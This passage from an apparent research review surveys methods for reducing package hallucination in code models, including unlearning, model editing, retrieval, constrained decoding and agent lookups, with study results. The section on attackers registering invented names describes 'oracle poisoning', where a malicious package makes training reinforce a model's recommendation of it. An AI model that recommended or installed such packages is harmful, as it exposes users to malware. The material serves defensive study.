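In a smaller experiment for *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three models on real packages for 50 prompts, as a comparison for their own method. DeepSeek Coder's hallucination rate fell from 40.9 to 1.9 percent on those 50 prompts, but only from 44.1 to 21.4 percent on others. It had mostly learned what to answer to particular prompts. A model trained on 560,000 examples may generalise better.

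The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, invented no packages because they almost stopped naming any when the researchers asked them for `pip install` commands.

### Facts that are new to the model

If fine-tuning does teach a model new package names, it may also cause new errors. Researchers had long suspected that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts.

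The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other facts. After training only on unknown facts, it still correctly answered 95.6 percent of the questions it had reliably known if training stopped early, but only 55.8 percent if training continued until it had learned every example. A model trained only on reliably known facts stayed above 98 percent in both cases. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts therefore prevented most of this loss.

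Later work suggests that much of this damage is forgetting. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points when the made-up places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they had codes. If unfamiliar facts just taught the model to guess, both kinds should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names.

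Package names resemble each other in this way. Adding many new names that begin with `react-` to a model could disrupt its recall of existing ones, although no known study has tested this.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. In their experiments with real facts, this cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1 percent of the new ones. Training only those layers would suit a developer who wants to change how a model answers without teaching it new packages.

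The mix of new and known facts in the training data also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented biographies. The damage was greatest when every training example of one type, such as people's universities, was new to the model. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

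Fine-tuning may also affect how a model guesses. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studies questions a model cannot answer, rather than facts it has forgotten, and reports that the model's wrong answers tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. Changing those training answers to "I don't know" can therefore teach it to abstain. Spracklen and colleagues' training lists contained only real packages, so they gave the models no examples of abstaining.

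These experiments used general facts, so the size of the effect for packages is unknown. Both models that Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned invented fewer packages afterward, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

### Adaptive Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to stop producing particular content. It usually starts from a fixed list of things to remove, but nobody can list in advance all the package names a model might invent. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method called Adaptive Unlearning, which looks for new inventions during training:

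1. The model answers prompts that are known to provoke invented names. It then lists the packages its program requires and others that would be useful.
2. A checking program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI.
3. The program labels every token as part of a valid name, part of an invented name, or other text.
4. The model trains several times on these answers, with a different loss for each label.
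5. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it while keeping the same task.
6. The process starts again with the updated model.

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The total here is:

loss = 1.00 × L_valid + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

L_valid and L_other both use the ordinary training loss:

L = −(sum of ln p over the tokens with that label)

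Here p is the probability the model gives to each token, so training makes those tokens more likely. Because both terms have the same weight, the main distinction in practice is between invented names and everything else. For invented names, the loss is:

L_invented = ln(1 + (p_now ÷ p_before)^β)

p_before is the original model's probability for the invented name, p_now is the current model's, and β controls the strength of the effect. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and drops to about 0.10 once the name is ten times less likely. The pressure on the name therefore fades as it becomes rare. A simpler method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing the probability down with no such limit, which can damage the model's other abilities.

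One prompt was a request for a Python web framework that supports two interface standards, WSGI and ASGI. At first the model favoured the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. During training their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from almost zero to near certainty. Both of these replacements passed the PyPI check, but `wsgiref` comes with Python, so users don't need to install it.

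The loss for other text was essential. When an early version of the method left it out, the model's coding ability dropped severely.

The researchers tested two DeepSeek-Coder models and compared Adaptive Unlearning with three existing methods. Negative preference optimisation uses only the suppressing loss. Partial model collapse repeatedly trains a model on selected examples of its own output. The coding score is the average of four benchmarks.

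| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 14.2% | 66.1% | 17.6% | 76.2% |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

The rate of invented packages fell by 88 percent in the 7B model and 78 percent in the 16B model. The smaller model's coding score rose slightly, but the larger one lost 4.2 points, and its HumanEval score fell from 81.1 to 73.2 percent. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate with almost no loss of coding ability, so the better method for that model depends on how much of that ability a developer is willing to lose.

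Training began with 20 prompts chosen because they led to many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of those 20. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks.

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The 7B model's rate was 2.6 percent with the full method, 12.1 percent without L_invented, and 12.4 percent without L_valid. The two losses appear to work much better together.

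However, part of the difference may come from the training settings. The full method used a learning rate five times that of the two reduced versions, and its results came from the 60th saved checkpoint, while theirs came from the 15th. In the 16B model, removing L_valid raised the rate only from 6.1 to 7.1 percent, although that reduced version used a higher learning rate and trained for less time than the full method. Removing L_invented raised the rate to 24.1 percent, so suppressing invented names accounted for most of the reduction.

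Rewording the prompts also lowered the rate, from 10.7 percent with no rewordings to 3.9 percent with six, but with ten it was 6.3 percent. The rate was 13.8 percent with one training pass over each batch of answers and 4.0 percent with 14 passes.

*LLM Ghostbusters* describes the changes as surgical, citing KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original model's. For the 7B model, the divergence was 0.08 on code and 1.42 on package questions. But it was 0.99 on general instructions, a substantial change that coding benchmarks would not detect.

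### Editing a few parts of the model

Model editing changes only a small part of a model to correct a particular behaviour. Liu, Zhao and colleagues treat package hallucination as a faulty boundary between valid and invalid names. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 suggested the real packages `cffi` and `iris` for a weather-data task, along with the plausible but invented names `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`.

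Their method, BOUND, first chooses where to edit. The models consist of a stack of layers, each with seven large weight matrices: four for attention and three that process each token separately. BOUND computes a risk score at the point where the answer begins:

risk = score for invented names − λ × score for valid names

The number λ sets how much the valid names count toward the score. BOUND then estimates how strongly each matrix affects this score, averages the results over many prompts and selects the top five matrices in the whole model. Since the score covers only the first token of the answer, it could not distinguish `react-codeshift` from `react-codemod` if both began with the token `react-`.

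BOUND leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the five it selected. The adapters take up only 731 kilobytes on average. They train on this loss:

loss = 1.00 × L_valid + 0.15 × L_invented + 0.03 × L_drift

L_valid rewards a list of the real packages that the model had suggested. L_invented is the average of −ln(1 − p) over the invented names, where p is a name's length-adjusted probability. L_drift is the KL divergence from the original model on related prompts, a penalty similar to self-distillation.

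For each of three models, Liu, Zhao and colleagues collected prompts for which more than half of the answers contained an invented package. They edited each model using 50 of its prompts and tested it on 409 to 934 others, repeating this with four different sets of 50. The table shows the average mention-level rates.

| Model | Original, unseen prompts | BOUND, training prompts | BOUND, unseen prompts | Full fine-tuning, unseen prompts |
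|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 44.1% | 7.5% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 14.2% | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.6% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 25.7% |

On average, BOUND lowered the rate by 80 percent on the training prompts and 65 percent on unseen ones. The unseen prompts describe different tasks, so the result on them is better evidence of generalisation than the result on the reworded prompts used to test Adaptive Unlearning. However, the unseen prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, Spracklen and colleagues' description-based prompts.

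Some of Qwen3's improvement may come from naming fewer packages. The share of its answers with at least one real package fell from 80 to 74 percent on the unseen prompts, while it rose for the other two models.

BOUND's improvement in package recommendations carried over only partly to other tasks. When the models wrote `pip install` commands, the average rate fell by 34 percent. When they wrote complete programs, the rate for imports fell by only 13 percent, from about 26 to 23 percent, and DeepSeek Coder barely improved. BOUND did little harm to coding ability, as HumanEval scores changed by no more than 1.4 points when each model had one attempt per problem.

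Liu, Zhao and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn and tested each model on 100 unseen prompts. With the full method, the average rate of invented packages was 15.1 percent. Editing five random matrices raised it to 21.5 percent, so choosing the location helped. Removing L_invented raised it to 56.5 percent, which is higher than the unedited models' rates on the larger set of prompts. So rewarding real names alone was harmful here, although it had worked for Spracklen and colleagues with 560,000 examples. Removing L_valid lowered the rate to about 3 percent, but only 15 percent of answers still contained a real package.

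BOUND and Adaptive Unlearning both take their valid package names from the model's own answers. This limits the risk of teaching the model unfamiliar facts, but it also means neither method adds packages the model has never suggested. Both methods change how likely the model is to suggest each name, and a user who needs an obscure package may still not get it.

### When an attacker registers the name

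Filtered fine-tuning, Adaptive Unlearning and BOUND all rely on the registry to decide which names are valid. An attacker can exploit this by registering a name that a model invents.

Suppose a model gives the same invented name in 90 percent of its answers to a prompt, and an attacker publishes malware under that name before the developers save their copy of the registry. Adaptive Unlearning will label the name as valid and make the model even more likely to produce it. If the developers test the model against the same copy, its measured error rate will fall, because the malicious package counts as a correct answer. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning and warns that nothing in the training process would reveal it.

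Few labels are likely to change this way by accident, since only about 1 percent of the invented names in Churilov's study gained a package within six months. But an attacker can choose the names that models repeat most often, which also appear most often in the training data. Even if the registry later removed the package, the model would continue to favour the name until somebody trained it again.

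BOUND partly guards against attackers who register invented names. It counts a package as valid only if it was first released before the model's knowledge cutoff, so registering a name after seeing the model's answers does not make it valid. But an attacker could have registered a name before the cutoff because an older model invented it, and different models invent some of the same names. The rule also labels every genuine package released after the cutoff as invented, which trains the model to avoid new software.

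*LLM Ghostbusters* recommends using a copy of the registry audited for malicious registrations. Developers could narrow the audit by comparing copies from different dates. If an earlier model invented a name that wasn't in the registry then but is now, they could leave answers containing it out of the training data until somebody has reviewed the package.

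## Supplying the registry: retrieval, lookup and constrained decoding

Developers can also reduce invented packages without retraining the model, by changing the prompt or how the software chooses tokens. Retrieval adds real package names to the prompt, but the model may not use them. Constrained decoding blocks unregistered names as the model writes an installation command. In one study, it reduced the rate of invented packages to zero. Neither method ensures that a package suits the task or is safe to install.

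### Adding package names to the prompt

For retrieval, Spracklen and colleagues built an index of the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI. For each package, they had Llama 2 write five questions that the package could help answer. Removing duplicates left 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For each request, a search program found the five statements closest in meaning to it and added them to the prompt.

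Retrieval lowered the rate of invented packages from 16.14 to 12.24 percent for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.28 to 13.40 percent for CodeLlama 7B. But it added little to fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned models also used retrieval and self-refinement, in which the model checks its own answer, their rates fell only from 2.66 to 2.40 percent for DeepSeek and from 10.27 to 9.32 percent for CodeLlama.

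The test probably favoured retrieval, because half of the prompts came from descriptions of heavily downloaded packages, most of which would have been in the index. But the index covered only about 3 percent of PyPI, so a request that needed an obscure package would usually have retrieved better-known ones instead.

Djire and colleagues tested retrieval on eight small models in four languages, again adding five results to each prompt. The table shows the average mention-level rates.

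| Language | Ordinary sampling | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In the detailed results, however, retrieval beat ordinary sampling in 24 combinations, and in 19 it had the lowest rate of the eight methods tested.

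Seven of the eight failures were in JavaScript. Gemma 3 1B's rate fell from 39.9 to 2.9 percent in Rust but rose from 33.7 to 60.9 percent in JavaScript. If small models mostly copy the names they are shown, the JavaScript index may have supplied bad ones. Djire and colleagues do not identify the fault, but they recommend checking the npm index and the search settings before using them.

Retrieval helped less in other tests. In the PackMonitor study, Liu and colleagues used HFuzzer, in which one model keeps writing new coding tasks to find ones that make another model invent packages. Retrieval lowered the mention-level rate from 8.39 to 5.77 percent for DeepSeek Coder, but it changed the rates of the other four models by less than one percentage point. Two Llama models gave more answers containing an invented package with retrieval than without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added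 text made the models overconfident.

In Rust, Zheng and colleagues retrieved from the 10,000 most downloaded crates and added a list of standard-library modules to the prompt. This changed the rates of three models by less than two points, whereas rates in Djire and colleagues' Rust tests fell by an average of 25 points. The difference may come from the task. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages, which a model can copy from the prompt, while Zheng and colleagues extracted names from finished code. In addition, many of the names Zheng and colleagues counted as invented were real modules, and a list of crates would not change those.

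Retrieval can fail because the index lacks the right package, the search returns the wrong entries, or the model does not use them. An attacker could also publish a package whose description matches common requests. Restricting the index to popular packages makes this attack harder but excludes the obscure packages that a model may need the most help with.

### When the documentation is wrong

CloudAPIBench, the test of common and rare cloud functions, shows that retrieval can help a model with unfamiliar functions but harm answers it would otherwise get right. Jain and colleagues had each model write a function call, then used the function's name to search the documentation. They added the result to the prompt and had the model try again.

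They also controlled how often the search succeeded. In the main test, it returned one entry per task, and that entry described the right function half the time. They compared two methods: adding documentation to every task, and selective retrieval, which adds it only if the first call names a function missing from the index or the model's confidence in the name is below 0.8. The table shows the share of valid calls.

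| Model | Common: no retrieval | Common: always | Common: selective | Rare: no retrieval | Rare: always | Rare: selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 69.27% | 86.83% | 34.83% | 51.31% | 55.43% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 69.76% | 88.78% | 24.72% | 49.44% | 46.44% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 61.95% | 88.29% | 12.36% | 46.44% | 43.07% |

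GPT-4o's success on common functions fell by 39 points, to 54.63 percent, when it always received documentation. If half of these functions came with the right entry and GPT-4o succeeded on at least 94 percent of those, it succeeded on no more than about 15 percent of the rest. This rough estimate suggests that a wrong entry usually led to a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o could use most of these functions correctly without documentation.

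StarCoder2-3B needed the search to return the right entry more than 80 percent of the time to do as well on common functions as it did without retrieval. Even inaccurate searches improved its results on rare functions, because its success rate on them without retrieval was only 11.61 percent. When half of the searches succeeded, returning two or more entries hurt its results on common functions less than returning one.

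Selective retrieval avoided most of the harm. GPT-4o received documentation for few common functions and about half of the rare ones, and its overall success rose from 66.4 to 74.6 percent. It also did better on rare functions than when documentation was always retrieved, probably because wrong documentation replaced fewer correct answers.

Checking the index alone was less effective on rare functions. StarCoder2-3B succeeded on 35.96 percent of them with this check and 46.07 percent when it always received documentation. The check missed calls to real functions that were wrong for the task or had the wrong arguments. A registry lookup similarly misses suggested packages that are real but unsuitable.

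Success also depended on what the documentation contained. When the search always found the right entry, StarCoder2-3B's overall success rose from 41.80 percent to 52.73 percent with the function's name alone, and to 86.82 percent with a list of its arguments. The full documentation gave 88.75 percent but added 685 tokens to the prompt, 13 times as many as the list of arguments. This suggests that retrieving a package's name may be enough to install the right package but not to use it correctly.

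### Temperature and sampling

Other methods change how the software chooses tokens, without giving the model any information from the registry. Three common settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling:

- Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most probable tokens up to a combined probability of p.
- Min-p removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

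Spracklen and colleagues expected these settings to reduce the rate of invented packages, but it rose by 1.16 percent on average. This seems to conflict with their finding that lower temperatures and greedy decoding, which also favour likely tokens, reduced the rate.

Much of the benefit of a lower temperature comes from avoiding settings above 1, where OpenAI's models invented packages at sharply higher rates. At ordinary temperatures, removing unlikely tokens helps little, especially since many invented names are likely outputs.

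The effect of greedy decoding depends on whether the model's most likely name is real. Suppose there are two kinds of prompt, and the model gives one package name in each answer:

| Prompt | Most likely name | Chance of an invented name when sampling | With greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Real, with probability 0.70 | 30% | 0% |
| B | Invented, with probability 0.60 | 60% | 100% |

Greedy decoding raises the overall rate from 45 to 50 percent with equal numbers of each prompt, but lowers it from 40 to 33 percent with two A prompts for every B prompt. The rate also changed in both directions in Djire and colleagues' tests. Averaged over the four languages, it fell from 46.9 to 23.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and rose from 38.9 to 51.7 percent for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B.

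Greedy decoding also produced shorter lists, with 47,796 package references in Python compared with 79,965 under ordinary sampling. Longer lists tended to contain a larger share of invented names, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer packages.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain because one set of published figures may be wrong. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the rates for greedy decoding and random sampling are identical to one decimal place in all four languages, and eight such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

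### Comparing predictions within and between models

Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are more probable in one set of predictions than in another. The original version compares a larger model with a smaller one. DoLa, a variant, compares the late and early layers of a single model, on the theory that later layers carry more factual knowledge.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* that making this comparison at every token can disrupt easy predictions, so they trained a small program to decide when to make it. Across nine models, the average rate of invented packages fell from 15.9 percent under greedy decoding to 12.6 percent in Python, and from 12.3 to 8.4 percent in JavaScript. The rate rose in only one of the 18 combinations of model and language.

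Djire and colleagues got worse results with a simplified version, which replaced the trained program with a fixed rule that applied the comparison whenever the model's predictions were sufficiently uncertain. The average rate was 33.8 percent, higher than with ordinary sampling, but the two DeepSeek models account for this increase. The other six models averaged 25.2 percent, lower than with ordinary sampling (29.3 percent) but higher than with greedy decoding (21.7 percent). The trained program may therefore be essential, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

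A related method called nudging uses a second model to supply tokens when the main model's confidence is low. It gave some of the lowest hallucination rates in JavaScript, where retrieval did badly. But it could also damage the code. With nudging, 29 percent of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's Rust programs contained a syntax error. These methods can draw out knowledge that a model has but does not reliably use, but they cannot add knowledge of a package it has never learned.

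### Having the model check its answer

To test self-refinement, Spracklen and colleagues asked each model whether the packages it had named were valid. If a model said no, they had it answer again without the rejected names, up to five times. DeepSeek Coder's hallucination rate fell from 16.14 to 13.04 percent, but CodeLlama's barely changed, from 26.28 to 25.51 percent. This fits CodeLlama's tendency to accept most package names as valid.

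Self-refinement and greedy decoding gave the same average rate, 25.6 percent, for the small models that Djire and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B benefited most from self-refinement, which lowered its rate from 24.5 percent in both Python and JavaScript to 10.8 percent in Python and 9.9 percent in JavaScript. In Zheng and colleagues' Rust tests, self-refinement lowered the rates of three models by 2 to 3 points, more than retrieval did.

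The gains in Djire and colleagues' study appeared in recommended lists but not in complete programs. Self-refinement also takes longer, because the model produces more text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised the average time per answer by 5 to 94 percent, depending on the model.

### Blocking unregistered names

PackMonitor makes unregistered names impossible to write in the commands it monitors. Liu and colleagues built it on the fact that a registry is a finite list, so software can check a name character by character while the model is writing it. The method works as follows:

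1. A parser follows the output and looks for the code blocks that models use to set commands apart from explanations.
2. When a line in a code block begins with `pip install`, the parser turns on the restriction. It leaves explanations and ordinary code alone.
3. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue the current text towards a name on the list.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the model chooses among those that remain.
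5. The model can end the name only when the text matches a complete entry on the list.

The third step must search 706,618 names quickly. PackMonitor turns the list into a deterministic finite automaton, a map of which characters may follow each partial name. It also breaks each token in the model's vocabulary into characters, because a single token may contain several.

Suppose the list contains only the two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, and the model starts to write `react-codeshift`, as in the earlier example. The software allows `react-` because a real name begins that way. It then blocks `codeshift`, so the model has to continue with `codemod`.

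| Name | Original probability | If the software discarded invalid names and drew again | With PackMonitor's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `react-codeshift` | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| `jscodeshift` | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| `react-codemod` | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The model originally gave `jscodeshift` a higher probability than `react-codemod`, but the restriction reverses the order. The software blocks the invented name only after the model has generated `react-`, which it cannot undo. Either tool would be reasonable here, but in other cases the only permitted ending could belong to an unrelated package.

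Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models with 1,000 HFuzzer tasks each. It reduced the share of invented packages from between 3.25 and 8.39 percent to zero. The drop to zero follows from the design, since the same list determined which names the models could write and which counted as valid. The researchers did not measure whether the substituted packages were useful.

The models still named packages under the restriction, so it did not work by stopping them from doing so. Four models named slightly fewer than before, and CodeLlama named about 50% more. HumanEval scores did not change for any model, which shows that the parser does not interfere with ordinary code. But HumanEval problems do not call for installation commands, so the restriction would rarely have turned on.

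PackMonitor increased the average time per answer by 7 to 28 percent. The paper gives the added time as 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but its measurements show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. Building the map of PyPI takes 4.4 seconds, so the software builds it once and saves a copy, which loads in less than a tenth of a second. Without the saved copy, answers took about three to six times as long as normal.

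**Coverage.** The tested version monitors only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not import lines, dependency files or the work of coding agents. A model could import an invented module and then be forced to write a different, registered name in the installation command. The command would work, but the program would still fail. The method also needs the model's token probabilities at every step, so a commercial model's provider could use it more easily than a customer could.

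The guarantee depends on the quality of the list of names. An old list blocks new packages, and a current one may include names that attackers have registered. Spracklen and colleagues reject simple filtering against the registry for this reason. They consider a curated list of known packages more effective, but note that somebody has to keep checking and updating it. Liu and colleagues' software accepts such lists, so a company could restrict a model to packages it has approved.

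### Valid names and useful packages

A lower rate of invented names does not make a model's recommendations useful. Djire and colleagues therefore built their test of whether packages suit a task into a package utility score. It combines precision, the measure described earlier, with recall, which uses the same reference group of similar packages:

precision = suggestions in the reference group ÷ all suggestions

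recall = suggestions in the reference group ÷ size of the group

utility = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model suggests four packages and two of them are in a group of five, its precision is 50 percent, its recall is 40 percent and its utility is about 44 percent. An answer with no packages scores zero.

Greedy decoding had the highest average utility, followed by self-refinement and nudging. Scores were low overall, averaging 15.5 percent when the reference group contained only the original package. The average was 4.3 percent with ten packages in the group, mainly because few answers named many of them. A developer usually needs one suitable package, not ten similar ones, so an answer that scores low against the larger group may still be good.

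Djire and colleagues also compared each model's recommendations with the packages the same model used when it wrote a program for the task. Average utility rose to 21 percent with this reference group. This comparison measures whether a model's recommendations agree with its own code, so a model that makes the same poor choice twice would still score well.

The utility comparison appears to leave out retrieval, the method with the lowest average rate of invented packages. It is therefore unclear whether retrieval led the models to better packages or only to real ones.

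### When the user supplies a false name

Methods that work on ordinary requests can fail when the prompt contains an invented package. Djire and colleagues repeated their tests with the 4,000 prompts that told models to install and use packages that don't exist. The table shows the average rates for the eight models.

| Language | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
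|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 73.3% | 77.1% | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| JavaScript | 76.2% | 77.4% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Ruby | 86.3% | 88.7% | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| Rust | 57.1% | 55.8% | 54.3% | 63.3% |

Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The best result was for Gemma 3 4B in Python, where retrieval reduced the rate from 77.2 to 11.4 percent. But most rates remained far above those for ordinary prompts, and in Rust retrieval raised the rate for six of the eight models.

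Greedy decoding gave almost no protection against invented packages, because when a prompt contains a package name, copying it is often the most likely continuation. Djire and colleagues make the same point about contrastive methods, which do not check whether the package exists.

The rate of invented packages can also fall while their number rises. With retrieval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's rate in Python fell from 73.2 to 41.0 percent, but its references to invented packages rose from 423 to 1,156. The rate fell only because the model also named many more real packages. A user who installed every package in its answers would have tried more invented ones with retrieval than without it.

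PackMonitor's restriction would block an unregistered name in an installation command even if the user asked for it. The model would then have to install something else or leave the package out. Telling the user that the package does not exist would be more helpful, but the restriction does not make the model do that.

### Agents that can check names

The benefit of package lookup depends on whether the agent uses it and what the agent does when a package is missing.

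Raj and Sahu's system runs the check automatically instead of leaving the decision to the model. After a failed check, it retries at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 before passing the task to another model. Most of the retries failed. A higher temperature may stop a model from repeating an invented name that it assigns a high probability, but the models received no new information about which packages exist. Retrieval could supply that information after a failed check, as selective retrieval did for cloud functions.

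How an agent checks a name also affects the risk. A registry search only reads information, but installing a Python or JavaScript package can run its publisher's code. If an attacker has registered the name, an agent that installs the package to see whether it exists exposes the computer to the attacker's code. Liu and colleagues warn that such code could steal data or reach other systems connected to the agent.

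Zheng and colleagues explain that Rust offers a convenient point for a check because mentioning a crate in a program does not download it. The developer or agent must also list it in a file called `Cargo.toml`, so software can compare the program with that file and look up new entries before the build begins. The check has to run before the build because crates can contain code that runs during compilation. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the check distinguish crates from modules and flag names that closely resemble existing crates.

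Once somebody has registered an invented name, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`, an agent can't detect the problem by lookup alone. It also needs information such as the package's release date, publisher and contents.
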